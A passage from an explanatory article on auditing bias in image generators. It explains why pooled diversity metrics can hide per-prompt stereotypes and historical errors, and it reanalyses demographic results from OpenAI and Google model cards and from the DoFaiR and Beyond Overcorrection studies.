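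A combined diversity figure can rise because a model has started drawing more women engineers, which is an improvement, or because it has started drawing the Founding Fathers as women, which is an error.

The two kinds of prompt also need different tolerances. An eight-point deviation from an even split may not matter for "a doctor", but a model that shows women in 8% of its pictures of the Founding Fathers gets about one picture in 12 obviously wrong. Averaging the two kinds separately also keeps results on ordinary requests from hiding failures on fixed prompts.

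Noise is also less of a problem for the fixed prompts. When the target is zero, errors can only go in one direction, so small samples can make the average failure rate imprecise but don't inflate it. Wrong labels could still make it systematically too high.

Dilution can still happen within the fixed group. If the group contains 500 named individuals and five historical groups, the individuals will dominate the average. The auditor can split the group further. Whether or not they do, they should list the worst contexts by name with their raw counts.

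### Conditional demographic disparity

People who audit job or loan decisions have a similar problem, because their data also fall into separate strata, such as applicants for different jobs. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed conditional demographic disparity, which measures the disparity between groups after taking the strata into account.

*Fairness in AI* (2024) gives an example in which 100 women apply for five jobs. The employer hires 40 of them and rejects 60, which looks unfair under the paper's definition because rejections outnumber hires. But the employer may have hired every woman who applied for the first four jobs and none who applied for the fifth. In that case, looking at each job separately would show that only the fifth has a problem.

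To get a single number, an auditor can average the disparities across jobs, weighted by the number of applicants. One common measure of disparity is women's share of the rejected applicants minus their share of the accepted ones. Suppose two jobs each attract 50 men and 50 women:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Disparity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 40 men, 10 women | 10 men, 40 women | +60 |
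| Job B | 10 men, 40 women | 40 men, 10 women | −60 |
| Weighted average | | | 0 |

Calculating the disparity within each job solves the problem seen at Berkeley, where women and men applied to different departments. But positive and negative disparities can still cancel out in the weighted average. Averaging their absolute values would prevent this, but would cause the inflation described earlier.

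*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* presents the measure as an aid to examining a case in context. The measure gives the size of a disparity, not a pass or fail. The paper also warns that searching every combination of attributes for a violation would tend to produce false positives. An auditor who uses the average should therefore report the result for each stratum next to it.

### The Vendi score

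All the measures so far require a label for each picture, such as the apparent gender of the person in it. Other measures need no labels and only compare outputs with one another. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced a well-known one, based on the effective number of species that ecologists use to describe a habitat. A forest with ten species has an effective number of ten if they are equally common, but close to one if almost every tree is an oak.

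The calculation has three steps:

1. A program turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the lists to compare every pair. The results form a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per picture. Identical pictures have a similarity of 1, and completely different ones have a similarity of 0.
2. The program divides the matrix by the number of pictures and finds its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue shows how much of the collection lies along one independent direction. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of different species.
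3. It calculates the entropy of the eigenvalues using natural logarithms, then takes the exponential to convert the entropy into an effective number.

For example, a set of three identical pictures of a man and one completely different picture of a woman has eigenvalues of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Their entropy is 0.56, and the score is the exponential of that, 1.75. With two pictures of each, the eigenvalues would be 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the score would be 2. Partial similarity counts too, so a set of two pictures with a similarity of 0.5 also scores 1.75.

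The score runs from 1, when all the outputs are identical, to the number of outputs, when all are completely different. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), finding the eigenvalues takes time proportional to the cube of the number of outputs. Doubling the number of outputs therefore makes that step take about eight times as long.

Pooling across prompts makes the score hard to interpret. Suppose a model has one stock picture for each of ten animals and returns it every time. If the ten pictures are completely different, a test with all ten prompts gives a score of 10. But all the variety comes from the prompts, and someone who asks for a fox a hundred times gets the same picture every time.

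### Removing the effect of the prompts

Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, separate the variety that comes from the model from the variety that comes from the prompts. They build a second similarity matrix for the prompts, then multiply each entry by the matching entry in the matrix for the outputs. Two items now count as similar only if both their prompts and their outputs are similar. With H for the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues,

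Conditional Vendi = exp[H(outputs and prompts together) − H(prompts)]

The ordinary Vendi score is the product of this conditional score and Information Vendi, which measures how closely the outputs follow the prompts. Subtracting the entropies corresponds to dividing the scores. Entropy splits in the same kind of way into average per-context entropy and mutual information.

The next table gives a simple example with equal numbers of pictures for "a nurse" and "an engineer". The two prompts count as completely different, and two pictures count as identical if they show the same gender and completely different if they don't.

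| | Vendi | Conditional Vendi | Information Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses women, all engineers men | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Half women for both | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Both models have a Vendi score of 2, but the conditional score shows that the first has no variety within either prompt. The conditional score therefore detects this kind of cancellation without gender labels.

To test the score, Jalali and colleagues generated pictures of ten kinds of animal with Stable Diffusion XL. They simulated ten increasingly varied models by using pictures of one kind of animal for the first, two kinds for the second, and so on up to ten. In one version of the test, the prompts asked only for "an animal", such as one resting under a tree, while in the other they named the animal.

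The Vendi score rose with the number of kinds of animal, whether or not the prompts named the animal. Conditional Vendi rose clearly when the prompts didn't name it, but only slightly when they did. Jalali and colleagues attribute the slight rise to backgrounds and other details. They found the same pattern for fruit and for another image model, PixArt-Σ. The results also closely matched a simpler check, the average of the ordinary Vendi scores within each known group of prompts.

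This is good evidence that the method can separate the two sources of variety when the groups are clear. But the conditional score is still an average. Jalali and colleagues prove that, for well-separated groups of prompts, a version of it approximates a weighted geometric mean of the groups' Vendi scores, so higher scores in other groups can hide a low score in one.

In their results for a related model, PixArt-α, the conditional score was 82.81 for prompts about dogs and 21.29 for prompts about aeroplanes. The weighted geometric mean of the two would be 42.0 if the groups were equally common, but 81.7 if dogs made up 99% of the prompts. The lack of variety in the aeroplanes would then be almost invisible.

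Like entropy, both versions of the score do not account for the target. They also depend on what the embedding captures. Jalali and colleagues used a general-purpose image embedding, and with that kind of embedding, pictures of male doctors in many different rooms could score high.

Sample size is another limitation. In tests on a large collection of captioned photographs, the full conditional score was still changing at 25,000 samples, while a version that uses only the 10,000 largest eigenvalues settled before 15,000. The method needs only one output per prompt, as long as the test includes many similar prompts. But an auditor with a fixed list of contexts can more easily generate many pictures for each and report their Vendi scores separately.

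### Diversity within and across prompts in language models

Kirk and Mediratta make the same distinction for language models. Per-input diversity compares several answers to the same prompt, then averages the results over prompts. Cross-input diversity compares answers to different prompts, so it is a pooled measure.

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards it for answers that people are likely to prefer. Models trained with human feedback performed better on unfamiliar prompts but produced less diverse answers. The researchers measured diversity of wording, topic and logical content, because a model can rephrase the same idea many times.

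A later result suggests that a loss of variety can spread between prompts. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that after reinforcement learning, a model gave fewer different answers per question on average. The loss was greater on questions it had never solved, where trying different answers would have been most useful. According to the paper, this happens because the model becomes more repetitive on questions it can solve and carries the repetition over to the others. An average over all the questions would understate the loss on the unsolved ones.

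In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repetition in more recent models. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each from 25 language models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Random pairs from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

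Those random pairs mostly answer different requests, so they are a poor guide to what counts as repetitive. Jiang and colleagues describe them as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. For a fairer comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

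A similarity of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence of whether two answers share an idea. Some of the original effect remains, because Jiang's same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be, so we don't know how much of the repetition is peculiar to language models.

Schaeffer and colleagues also show why an effective number should be reported with the shares. They asked 15 models for metaphors about time and used another language model to label what each answer compared time to. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river and the rest were scattered over many alternatives. The effective number was 1.86, which a reader without the shares could easily take to mean two about equally common metaphors.

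Embedding-based measures can also rise more than the variety a reader would notice. Asking the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective rank, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, from 17.4 to 28.9 within individual models. The effective rank of the pooled answers from all 15 models rose from 43.7 to 120.2, a much larger gain than a user of any one model would see. The effective number of distinct ideas went from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not a statistically significant change.

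Poor outputs can also raise diversity scores, since a garbled answer differs from the others. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* therefore counts diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. An image auditor could likewise exclude deformed pictures and report the number excluded from each context.

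## Reading a published audit

Someone who didn't run an audit usually has only its summary figures. Developers publish these in the system card or model card that accompanies a new model and describes how they tested it. The cards rarely list results for each prompt, but two or three averages can be enough to work out how much the results must differ between prompts.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) is a good audit to practise on because its bias section has more detail than most. The addendum covers the image generator added to the GPT-4o model in March 2025 and compares it with DALL·E 3, the company's previous generator.

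### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI tested open prompts about individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and about groups, such as three construction workers. It reports three measures for each attribute:

- The class shares are the percentages of men and women, or of each race or skin tone, pooled over all the prompts.
- The frequency of heterogeneous outputs is the percentage of prompts that produce more than one value of the attribute in 20 tries.
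- Entropy runs from 0 to 1 for every attribute. OpenAI calls this measure "skew", although a higher value means less skew.

OpenAI gives the class shares only for information. It calls them hard to interpret across a wide set of prompts and expects the other two measures to be more useful. The results for gender were:

| | Men | Women | Entropy | Prompts showing more than one gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
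| Individuals, DALL·E 3 | 86% | 14% | 0.17 | 35% |
| Individuals, GPT-4o | 79% | 21% | 0.27 | 46% |
| Groups, DALL·E 3 | 61% | 35% | 0.82 | 95% |
| Groups, GPT-4o | 56% | 44% | 0.95 | 100% |

GPT-4o did better than DALL·E 3 on every measure. But the last two columns show that the gender split varied by prompt, which a reader couldn't tell from the 79% alone. More than half of the prompts about individuals produced only one gender. If each picture had a 21% chance of showing a woman, whatever the prompt, a set of 20 would include at least one woman 99% of the time.

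### Variety within and between prompts

A split of 79% men and 21% women has an entropy of

0.79 × log₂(1/0.79) + 0.21 × log₂(1/0.21) = 0.27 + 0.47 = 0.74 bits

OpenAI's figure is 0.27, so it can't be the entropy of the pooled pictures. The text suggests that it is an average of the entropies of individual prompts. If so, pooled entropy is the sum of that average and the mutual information between prompt and gender, which would make the mutual information the remaining 0.47 bits. (The first term in the calculation is also 0.27, but this is a coincidence.) Nearly two-thirds of the apparent variety would then come from differences between prompts, which someone who only requests pictures of a doctor will never see.

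For GPT-4o's pictures of groups, the pooled entropy is 0.99, close to OpenAI's figure of 0.95, so the pooled figure describes those pictures well, though it describes pictures of individuals badly.

The same arithmetic shows that some prompts about individuals must have produced mostly women. The entropy of a two-way split is always at least twice the share of the less common class, so an average entropy of 0.27 means that the less common gender on each prompt averaged at most 13.5% of the pictures. If women had been the less common gender on every prompt, they would have made up at most 13.5% of all the pictures, but they made up 21%. The other 7.5 points must come from prompts with a female majority, which must be at least about 7.5% of the set. These prompts lowered the overall male share to 79%, so the male-dominated prompts were more male than that figure suggests.

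GPT-4o's improvement over DALL·E 3 also looks smaller after this split. Pooled entropy for individuals rose by 0.16, from 0.58 to 0.74, but average entropy within prompts rose by only 0.10. Roughly a third of the apparent gain came from prompts becoming more different from one another, although rounding in the published figures makes that fraction uncertain.

OpenAI also reports entropy for race, with seven categories, and skin tone, with four. Seven equally common categories have an entropy of 2.81 bits and four have 2 bits, so OpenAI must have divided by these maximums if 1 means a uniform distribution. Dividing the pooled entropies in the same way gives these figures for GPT-4o:

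| | Pooled entropy (0 to 1) | OpenAI's figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, individuals | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Gender, groups | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Race, individuals | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Race, groups | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Skin tone, individuals | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Skin tone, groups | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

In pictures of individuals, gender depends heavily on the prompt, while race and skin tone vary much more than gender does between pictures from the same prompt. We would expect this pattern from occupational stereotypes, but OpenAI doesn't list its prompts or say which ones produced mostly women.

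OpenAI doesn't say how it averaged the entropies, so these calculations assume that it computed an entropy for each prompt and averaged the results. All six rows are consistent with this assumption but don't prove it. An average of per-prompt entropies can't exceed the pooled entropy, and none of OpenAI's figures does.

Small samples also lower the measured entropy. A prompt that produces 5% women will often produce none in 20 pictures, and its measured entropy is then zero. If OpenAI used the same 20 pictures for the entropy, this effect is at most about 0.04 for gender, which still leaves a gap of at least 0.43 for individuals. For race, the effect could be as large as 0.08, about half the race gap for individuals, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence that prompts differ.

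Some pictures are also missing. OpenAI explains that a chat request doesn't always produce a picture from DALL·E 3, and that it rescaled the shares to add up to 100%. It doesn't say how many pictures are missing, or why the shares for DALL·E 3's groups still add up to only 96%.

### A lenient test of variety

A prompt counts as heterogeneous if a single picture out of 20 differs from the rest. For a prompt that produces 5% women, the chance of at least one woman in 20 pictures is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. So this prompt will usually pass, even though a user would have to ask 20 times on average to see a woman.

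| Women on this prompt | Chance of passing with 20 pictures | Chance of passing with 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 88% | Almost 100% |

A model that drew 3% women on every prompt would score about 46%, the same as GPT-4o. We know GPT-4o doesn't do this, because 21% of its pictures of individuals showed women, but we couldn't tell from the score alone.

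Even the prompts that passed were probably quite lopsided. The other 54% had an entropy of zero, so the average of 0.27 has to come from the 46% that passed. Their average is therefore 0.59, slightly less than the entropy of a prompt with 17 men and three women.

Labelling errors can also make a prompt pass. If the software mislabels gender in 2% of pictures, a prompt that produces only men will still pass a third of the time. The problem is probably worse for skin tone, where shadow or warm light could change a face's label from "light" to "medium". GPT-4o's score for skin tone was 96%, and OpenAI's bias section gives no error rate for the labels.

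Generating more pictures also improves the result, as OpenAI acknowledges. Comparing GPT-4o with DALL·E 3 is reasonable if both got the same prompts and generated 20 pictures for each, but comparing either with a model from another audit is not. The 100% for groups isn't comparable with the 46% for individuals either, because 20 pictures of three workers contain 60 people, which gives a second gender many more chances to appear.

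### The test for ahistorical pictures

OpenAI separately tested fixed prompts, such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person", and scored each model on how often the people in its pictures had the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, remarked that this part of the card seemed inspired by Gemini's early mistakes.

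OpenAI rightly reports this score separately from the diversity figures, and it doesn't count departures from history as errors when the user asked for them.

But the 97% is itself a pooled figure. Suppose the test had 100 contexts with 20 pictures each. At least two very different models would get the same score:

| | 3% of pictures wrong in every context | 3 contexts always wrong |
|---|---|---|
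| Overall score | 97% | 97% |
| Contexts with at least one wrong picture | About 46 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| A user's chance of a correct picture within two tries | 99.9% everywhere | 0% in the three contexts |

The first model occasionally makes mistakes that a user can fix by trying again. The second is broken for three groups of people and works perfectly for the rest, which is closer to what Gemini's users described.

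OpenAI already had a measure that could distinguish these models, the frequency of heterogeneous outputs on fixed prompts. It notes that the correct value is 0% but doesn't publish the value it found. The frequency would be about 46% for the first model and at most 3% for the second. The second model's would be 0% if each broken context always failed in the same way, which is a reason to also publish the number of contexts with a wrong picture.

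The change from 92% to 97% is also hard to interpret without the number of contexts. In a test of 20 contexts, fixing one that had always failed would raise the score by five points. The mix of contexts matters too. If historical groups made up a tenth of the test and the model got 30% of those pictures wrong, it would still score 97% by getting everything else right.

OpenAI says GPT-4o "saturates" the test, meaning that the model has little room left to improve on it. That would be fair if the remaining 3% were labelling errors. If they were real errors in a few contexts, OpenAI could still learn from the test. A list of the failures would show which they are.

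### Google's Imagen 3 report

Google had published results for a similar pair of measures seven months earlier, in *Imagen 3*. The prompts were generic requests for pictures of people.

| | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine faces, pooled | 67.3% | 62.5% |
| Prompts with only one gender | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| Three lightest skin tones, pooled | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Prompts with only one skin-tone group | 25.9% | 19.7% |
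| Aged 30 or under, pooled | 55.6% | 58.2% |
| Prompts with only one age group | 36.2% | 25.9% |

Here the pooled figures hide an improvement. The share of masculine faces fell by less than five points, while the share of prompts that produced only one gender fell by more than two-thirds. For age, the pooled split became less even, but fewer prompts produced only one age group.

Google counts the prompts whose outputs all fall into one category, so that a model isn't rewarded when its opposite stereotypes cancel out across prompts. So at least one large developer knew about the problem by August 2024, although this doesn't show what Google had checked before it released Gemini's image feature that February.

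The 15.5% isn't comparable with the 54% of OpenAI's prompts that showed one gender, because the prompts differ and Google doesn't specify how many pictures it generated for each one. With five pictures per prompt, a model that drew 62.5% men on every prompt would produce a single gender on about 10% of prompts by chance. With 100, this would almost never happen, so a result of 15.5% would mean that many prompts were extremely one-sided.

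In a second, much larger test, a team outside the development group generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions, enough to estimate each profession's share of women to within about 10 points. But the report pools all 14,000 pictures and doesn't name any of the professions. It gives 36% feminine faces overall, up from 30% for Imagen 2.

In one case, the pooled figure still supports a conclusion about individual professions. Only 0.3% of the 14,000 pictures, or about 42, fell into the two darkest of the ten skin tones. Even if each of those pictures showed a different profession, they would cover only about 42 of the 140, so roughly 100 or more professions had no such picture among their 100.

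Google also split age by gender. Among feminine faces, 86% looked younger than 35, compared with 60% of masculine ones. A single figure for all faces would have been about 69% and hidden this difference. But the split is still pooled across professions, so it can't show whether Imagen 3 drew female surgeons younger than male surgeons or drew women mainly in jobs where it made everyone look young.

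For historically defined groups, *Imagen 3* describes only a qualitative check, which found that the model "matched user expected behavior". The paper doesn't give the number of prompts or errors, so a reader can't tell whether the testers tried five groups or 500.

### What later cards report

More recent cards report less. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions that specialised teams evaluated "representation", but gives no results. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) both advertise "historically accurate scenes" without reporting any test of who appears in them. The factuality scores in those two cards concern infographics and educational material.

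For further safety information, both cards refer to the underlying language model's card. For the Flash version, that card is Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. Its safety table covers harmful content, the tone of refusals and unjustified refusals, but has no row for demographics.

OpenAI has also stopped publishing these figures in its main image cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, contains no demographic or historical test, and neither does its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026). The short description of that model's card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page mentions capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance, so it is unclear whether the demographic tests have returned.

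| Card | Pooled demographic shares | Measure of variety within prompts | Test of fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3, August 2024 | Yes | Share of prompts with one category | Qualitative only |
| GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | Yes | Heterogeneity and entropy | One pooled score |
| Imagen 4, May 2025 | No | No | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image, November 2025 | No | No | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, February 2026 | No | No | No |
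| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | No | No | No |

None of the seven gives a demographic result for an individual prompt. The companies may run such tests internally, and the Imagen 4 card mentions representation, which suggests that Google did. But without published figures, outsiders can't check these tests and have to rely on independent audits such as Balestri's.

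OpenAI's reporting on harmful content has become more detailed. The Images 2.0 card pools every policy area and reports that 99.1% of adversarial prompts led to a safe result in the standard mode. The 2.5 card splits the results by area. For Sunburst, the higher-quality of its two models, 1.09% of the prompts led to an unsafe picture that reached the user. The rate was 0% for extremism and 2.86% for wrongdoing, which includes violent and nonviolent acts.

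The overall rate had fallen from 1.64% for Images 2.0, but the rate for wrongdoing had risen from 2.45%. Without the breakdown, nobody outside OpenAI would know about the rise. It is probably nothing to worry about. OpenAI doesn't publish the counts, but the percentages for wrongdoing fit a set of 245 prompts, which would mean that the number of unsafe pictures rose from six to seven. OpenAI also states that none of the changes in unsafe pictures was statistically significant.

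The same method makes the 0% for extremism less impressive. Those percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, and after 39 prompts without a failure the true rate could still be about 7%. Even so, the demographic results need this format, with a row for each area and a comparison with the previous model. If the number of prompts were printed too, readers wouldn't have to infer it.

### Rankings and pass marks in academic audits

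Academic papers usually describe their prompts in more detail, but their headline results can have the same weakness. *INFELM* (2025) compares several image generators and finds that most are polarised, producing mainly men for "a convict" and mainly women for "a cashier". It then averages the results for gender and skin tone and ranks DALL·E 3 best overall. DALL·E 3 did best on gender, but its skin tones were still polarised, so the overall ranking hides a weakness that the paper reports.

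Skin-tone biases can cancel out across prompts too. In sample pictures from *Who Defines Fairness?*, the unmodified generator drew mostly light-skinned people for "someone struggling financially" and mostly dark-skinned people for "a person suspected of crime". An audit that pooled the two prompts could report a reasonable range of skin tones while missing both stereotypes.

A pass mark doesn't help if it applies to a pooled figure. *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023) uses the 80% rule, a common fairness test. The researchers generated ten pictures for each of 340 prompts and divided the overall probability of showing a woman by that of showing a man. A ratio below 0.8 counts as bias against women, so a model needs at least 44.4% women to pass.

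A model that drew only men for half of the prompts and only women for the other half would have a perfect ratio of 1. The rule also checks only whether the stereotypically favoured group is too common, so Nano Banana, which drew 93.7% women in Balestri's audit, would pass with a ratio of about 15. GPT-4o's pictures of groups, with 44% women and a good mix on most prompts, would narrowly fail with a ratio of 0.79.

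### Questions to ask of any audit

1. Which prompts did the auditor use, and did open and fixed prompts get separate results?
2. What was the target for each kind of prompt, and where did it come from?
3. Did the auditor calculate the figure for each prompt before averaging, or only after pooling the pictures? If the report gives both entropies, how large is the gap?
4. How many pictures did each prompt get? A test for "more than one gender" means little without this number.
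5. Which prompts had the worst results, and how many of their pictures were wrong?
6. How many requests produced no picture or no usable label, and on which prompts?
7. How often are the labels wrong on the kinds of picture in the test?
8. If the audit compares two models, did both get the same prompts, with the same weights and the same number of tries?

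## Correcting the system with prompt instructions

The easiest way to correct a skewed image generator is to add words to the prompt. A developer can attach "from diverse racial groups" to every request, or give the language model that rewrites requests a standing instruction to vary the people in them. Neither method requires training, and the developer can undo both in minutes.

But the added words apply to "the Founding Fathers" as much as to "a doctor", which is probably why Gemini drew its German soldiers as it did. This will keep happening unless some part of the system first checks whether each request leaves the attribute open.

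A diversity instruction is also an indirect way to meet a distributional constraint, because the generator handles each request separately. If it gets "a doctor" and an instruction to be diverse, it still has to draw one person, and it could make the same choice every time. The instruction can have more effect on a picture of a group, which can show several kinds of people at once, and many fixed prompts name groups.

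### The DoFaiR benchmark

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* measured the damage in 2024 on DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2, both now old. Its DoFaiR benchmark has 756 pairs of a historical event and a group of people who took part in it, 600 for race and 156 for gender. The researchers had GPT-4o suggest events since 1700 from six parts of the world. They searched Wikipedia for each event and had GPT-4o identify from the results which races or genders took part. Two people checked 130 pairs and found about 93% of the labels correct.

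The researchers first prompted for the faces of representative people from the group, then tried adding two instructions from earlier work. One was for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other was the condition "if all individuals can be" a member of the group "irrespective of their skin color or races". They also used matching versions for gender. FairFace labelled every face it found, using seven racial groups and two genders.

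DoFaiR measures a picture's racial accuracy as the share of seven racial groups that it correctly shows or leaves out. Excess diversity is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in the real event, divided by seven. For example, if everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, its accuracy is 5/7, or 71%, and its excess diversity is 2/7, or 29%.

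These two measures are enough to separate the two kinds of error. Wrong labels are the sum of groups wrongly added and groups wrongly left out, while excess diversity is the first minus the second. So

wrongly added = (wrong labels + excess diversity)/2

wrongly left out = (wrong labels − excess diversity)/2

The last two columns below use these formulas, multiplied by seven to give the number of groups per picture.

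| DALL·E 3, race | Accuracy | Excess diversity | Groups wrongly added | Groups wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.9% | 19.0% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 28.4% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| "Irrespective of" race | 56.4% | 31.0% | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Both instructions lowered accuracy by more than eight percentage points. About nine in ten of the net extra groups they added had not taken part in the event. Even without an instruction, DALL·E 3 added nearly two wrong groups per picture, though some of those may be labelling errors, since the labelling software can add a group by misreading a single face in a crowd.

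Stable Diffusion's accuracy on race fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with the "irrespective" wording and 58.6% with the "diverse" one.

The damage also varied by event. With an instruction, DALL·E 3 showed more racial groups for 54.7% of the events, while the number of groups didn't rise for the other 45%. Accuracy fell for 63.8% of the events that showed more groups, or about 35% of all events.

The paper's headline result is that the instructions increased the divergence from real diversity levels by an average of 181.66%, which hides some of this variation. The average combines four increases for DALL·E 3, which were 50% and 63% for race and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender increases are so large partly because excess diversity started at only 5.2%.

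### What pooled shares would have shown

The researchers chose events to represent many different groups, but the balance is only partial. White people are a dominant group in 272 of the 600 race entries, while each of the other six groups is dominant in 60 to 107.

Suppose a generator ignored the event and picked one racial group at random for each picture, in the same proportions as the benchmark's dominant groups. Its pooled shares would match the benchmark's almost exactly, but it would pick a group that was dominant at the event only about a quarter of the time. DoFaiR would expose such a generator because it compares each picture with the event it depicts. But its accuracy score is still generous, because most events involved only two or three of the seven groups and a generator gets credit for leaving out the rest. By the paper's counts, a generator that drew only white people for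 every event would score about 72%, higher than DALL·E 3 did in any of the race tests.

Those counts may not be exact, because the matching gender counts put men in 158 of 156 events. Still, an accuracy of 65% or 70% on this benchmark is less impressive than it sounds. The fall after the instructions looks real, because a second score that assesses present and absent groups separately fell by a similar amount, from 60.0% to about 52%.

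### Stating the facts first

The researchers first tried to restore accuracy by having a language model think step by step before DALL·E 3 drew an image. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on race but hardly helped with gender. They explain that the language model could correctly infer that only men had taken part in an event, but then plan to change that in the image because the prompt still asked for diversity.

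Their main remedy, Fact-Augmented Intervention, gives the image model the facts:

1. A language model answers a question about who took part in the event, either from memory or after reading passages retrieved from Wikipedia.
2. It turns the answer into an instruction about which groups to show.
3. The system adds that instruction to the prompt, which still contains the request for diversity.

| DALL·E 3, accuracy on race | "From diverse racial groups" | "Irrespective of" race |
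|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| With step-by-step thinking | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| With facts from memory | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| With facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

With retrieval, accuracy was higher than DALL·E 3's 64.9% accuracy without a diversity instruction, but the pictures still contained about 1.6 wrong racial groups each.

The comparison also favours retrieval, because GPT-4o produced the benchmark's labels from Wikipedia passages and the remedy found its passages with the same kind of queries. The retrieval remedy could therefore agree with the labels even where both were wrong. The human check suggests that this affects few entries, but a test against separate historical sources would be more convincing.

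### A near-perfect score with one label in five wrong

Excess diversity is a signed average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The gender results show how misleading this can be. For gender, each picture has two labels, one for men and one for women.

| DALL·E 3, gender | Excess diversity | Wrong labels | Wrongly added | Wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 5.22% | 21.64% | 13.4% | 8.2% |
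| "From diverse gender groups" | 21.33% | 28.32% | 24.8% | 3.5% |
| The same, with facts from memory | 3.85% | 19.78% | 11.8% | 8.0% |
| "Irrespective of" gender, with facts from Wikipedia | 0.94% | 20.75% | 10.8% | 9.9% |

The last row comes close to the ideal score of zero, yet more than a fifth of its labels are wrong. From the first row to the last, excess diversity fell by more than four-fifths, while the share of wrong labels fell by less than one percentage point. Much of the apparent improvement came from leaving out more people who should have been included. The version with facts from memory made fewer errors but had a worse signed score.

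The percentages also imply how many pictures are behind each row. With one picture per event and two labels per picture, the last row fits 106 pictures, with 23 labels wrongly added and 21 wrongly left out. The first row fits 134 pictures, with 36 added and 22 left out. The benchmark has 156 gender events, so the last row, which has the best signed score, is missing about a third of them. DALL·E 3 may have refused some prompts, or FairFace may have found no face in some pictures. With samples this small and this different, a gain of less than one point in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

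The published table's gender results for "from diverse gender groups" need checking before use because they are identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, to two decimal places on all four measures. They probably belong to DALL·E 3. They are consistent with a sample of 143 pictures, close to the 142 for DALL·E 3 with the other instruction, whereas Stable Diffusion's other gender rows are consistent with 155 and 156. Using them for DALL·E 3 also reproduces the 181.66% average exactly. The first and last rows above are not affected.

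### Deciding for each prompt

Fact-Augmented Intervention adds a diversity instruction to every prompt and then tries to limit the harm. The alternative is a gate, a step that selects which attributes to vary, if any, based on the prompt. If gender is one of them, the system can pick a gender at random from the target distribution and write it into the prompt.

*Beyond Overcorrection* tested a gate of this kind with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The language model Llama 3 filled in the gender and race several times in a sentence about the face of, for example, a pope, and a majority vote decided which values were appropriate. One version of the system added these values to the prompt, and another steered the image model towards them during generation. For comparison, a third version had no gate and steered every image towards a random gender and race.

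The benchmark measures precision, which falls when a model shows people who don't belong, such as a female pope, and recall, which falls when it leaves out people who do, for example by drawing only male CEOs. Both gated versions scored higher than the ungated one on precision, and writing the attributes into the prompt gave the best results on both measures.

The benchmark also combines precision and recall into one score. Adobe's Firefly scored highest of the nine existing models tested, although it was also the most likely to add people who didn't belong. Its high recall on open prompts offset its errors on fixed ones.

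The test had only 60 prompts, and some of its answers are doubtful. For instance, it lists "olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a fixed race. Most of its fixed prompts, such as "samurai" and "nun", are also familiar enough for any large language model to recognise. A gate is more likely to fail on obscure groups.

When a gate fails on a prompt, it will probably fail on that prompt every time. A majority vote removes random mistakes, but it makes a consistent misunderstanding more likely to determine the result.

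A gate produces text, so it takes much less compute to test than an image generator. A developer can run it on thousands of names of people, parliaments and armies without generating any images. These tests also need separate results for open and fixed prompts.

### Instructions written for each prompt

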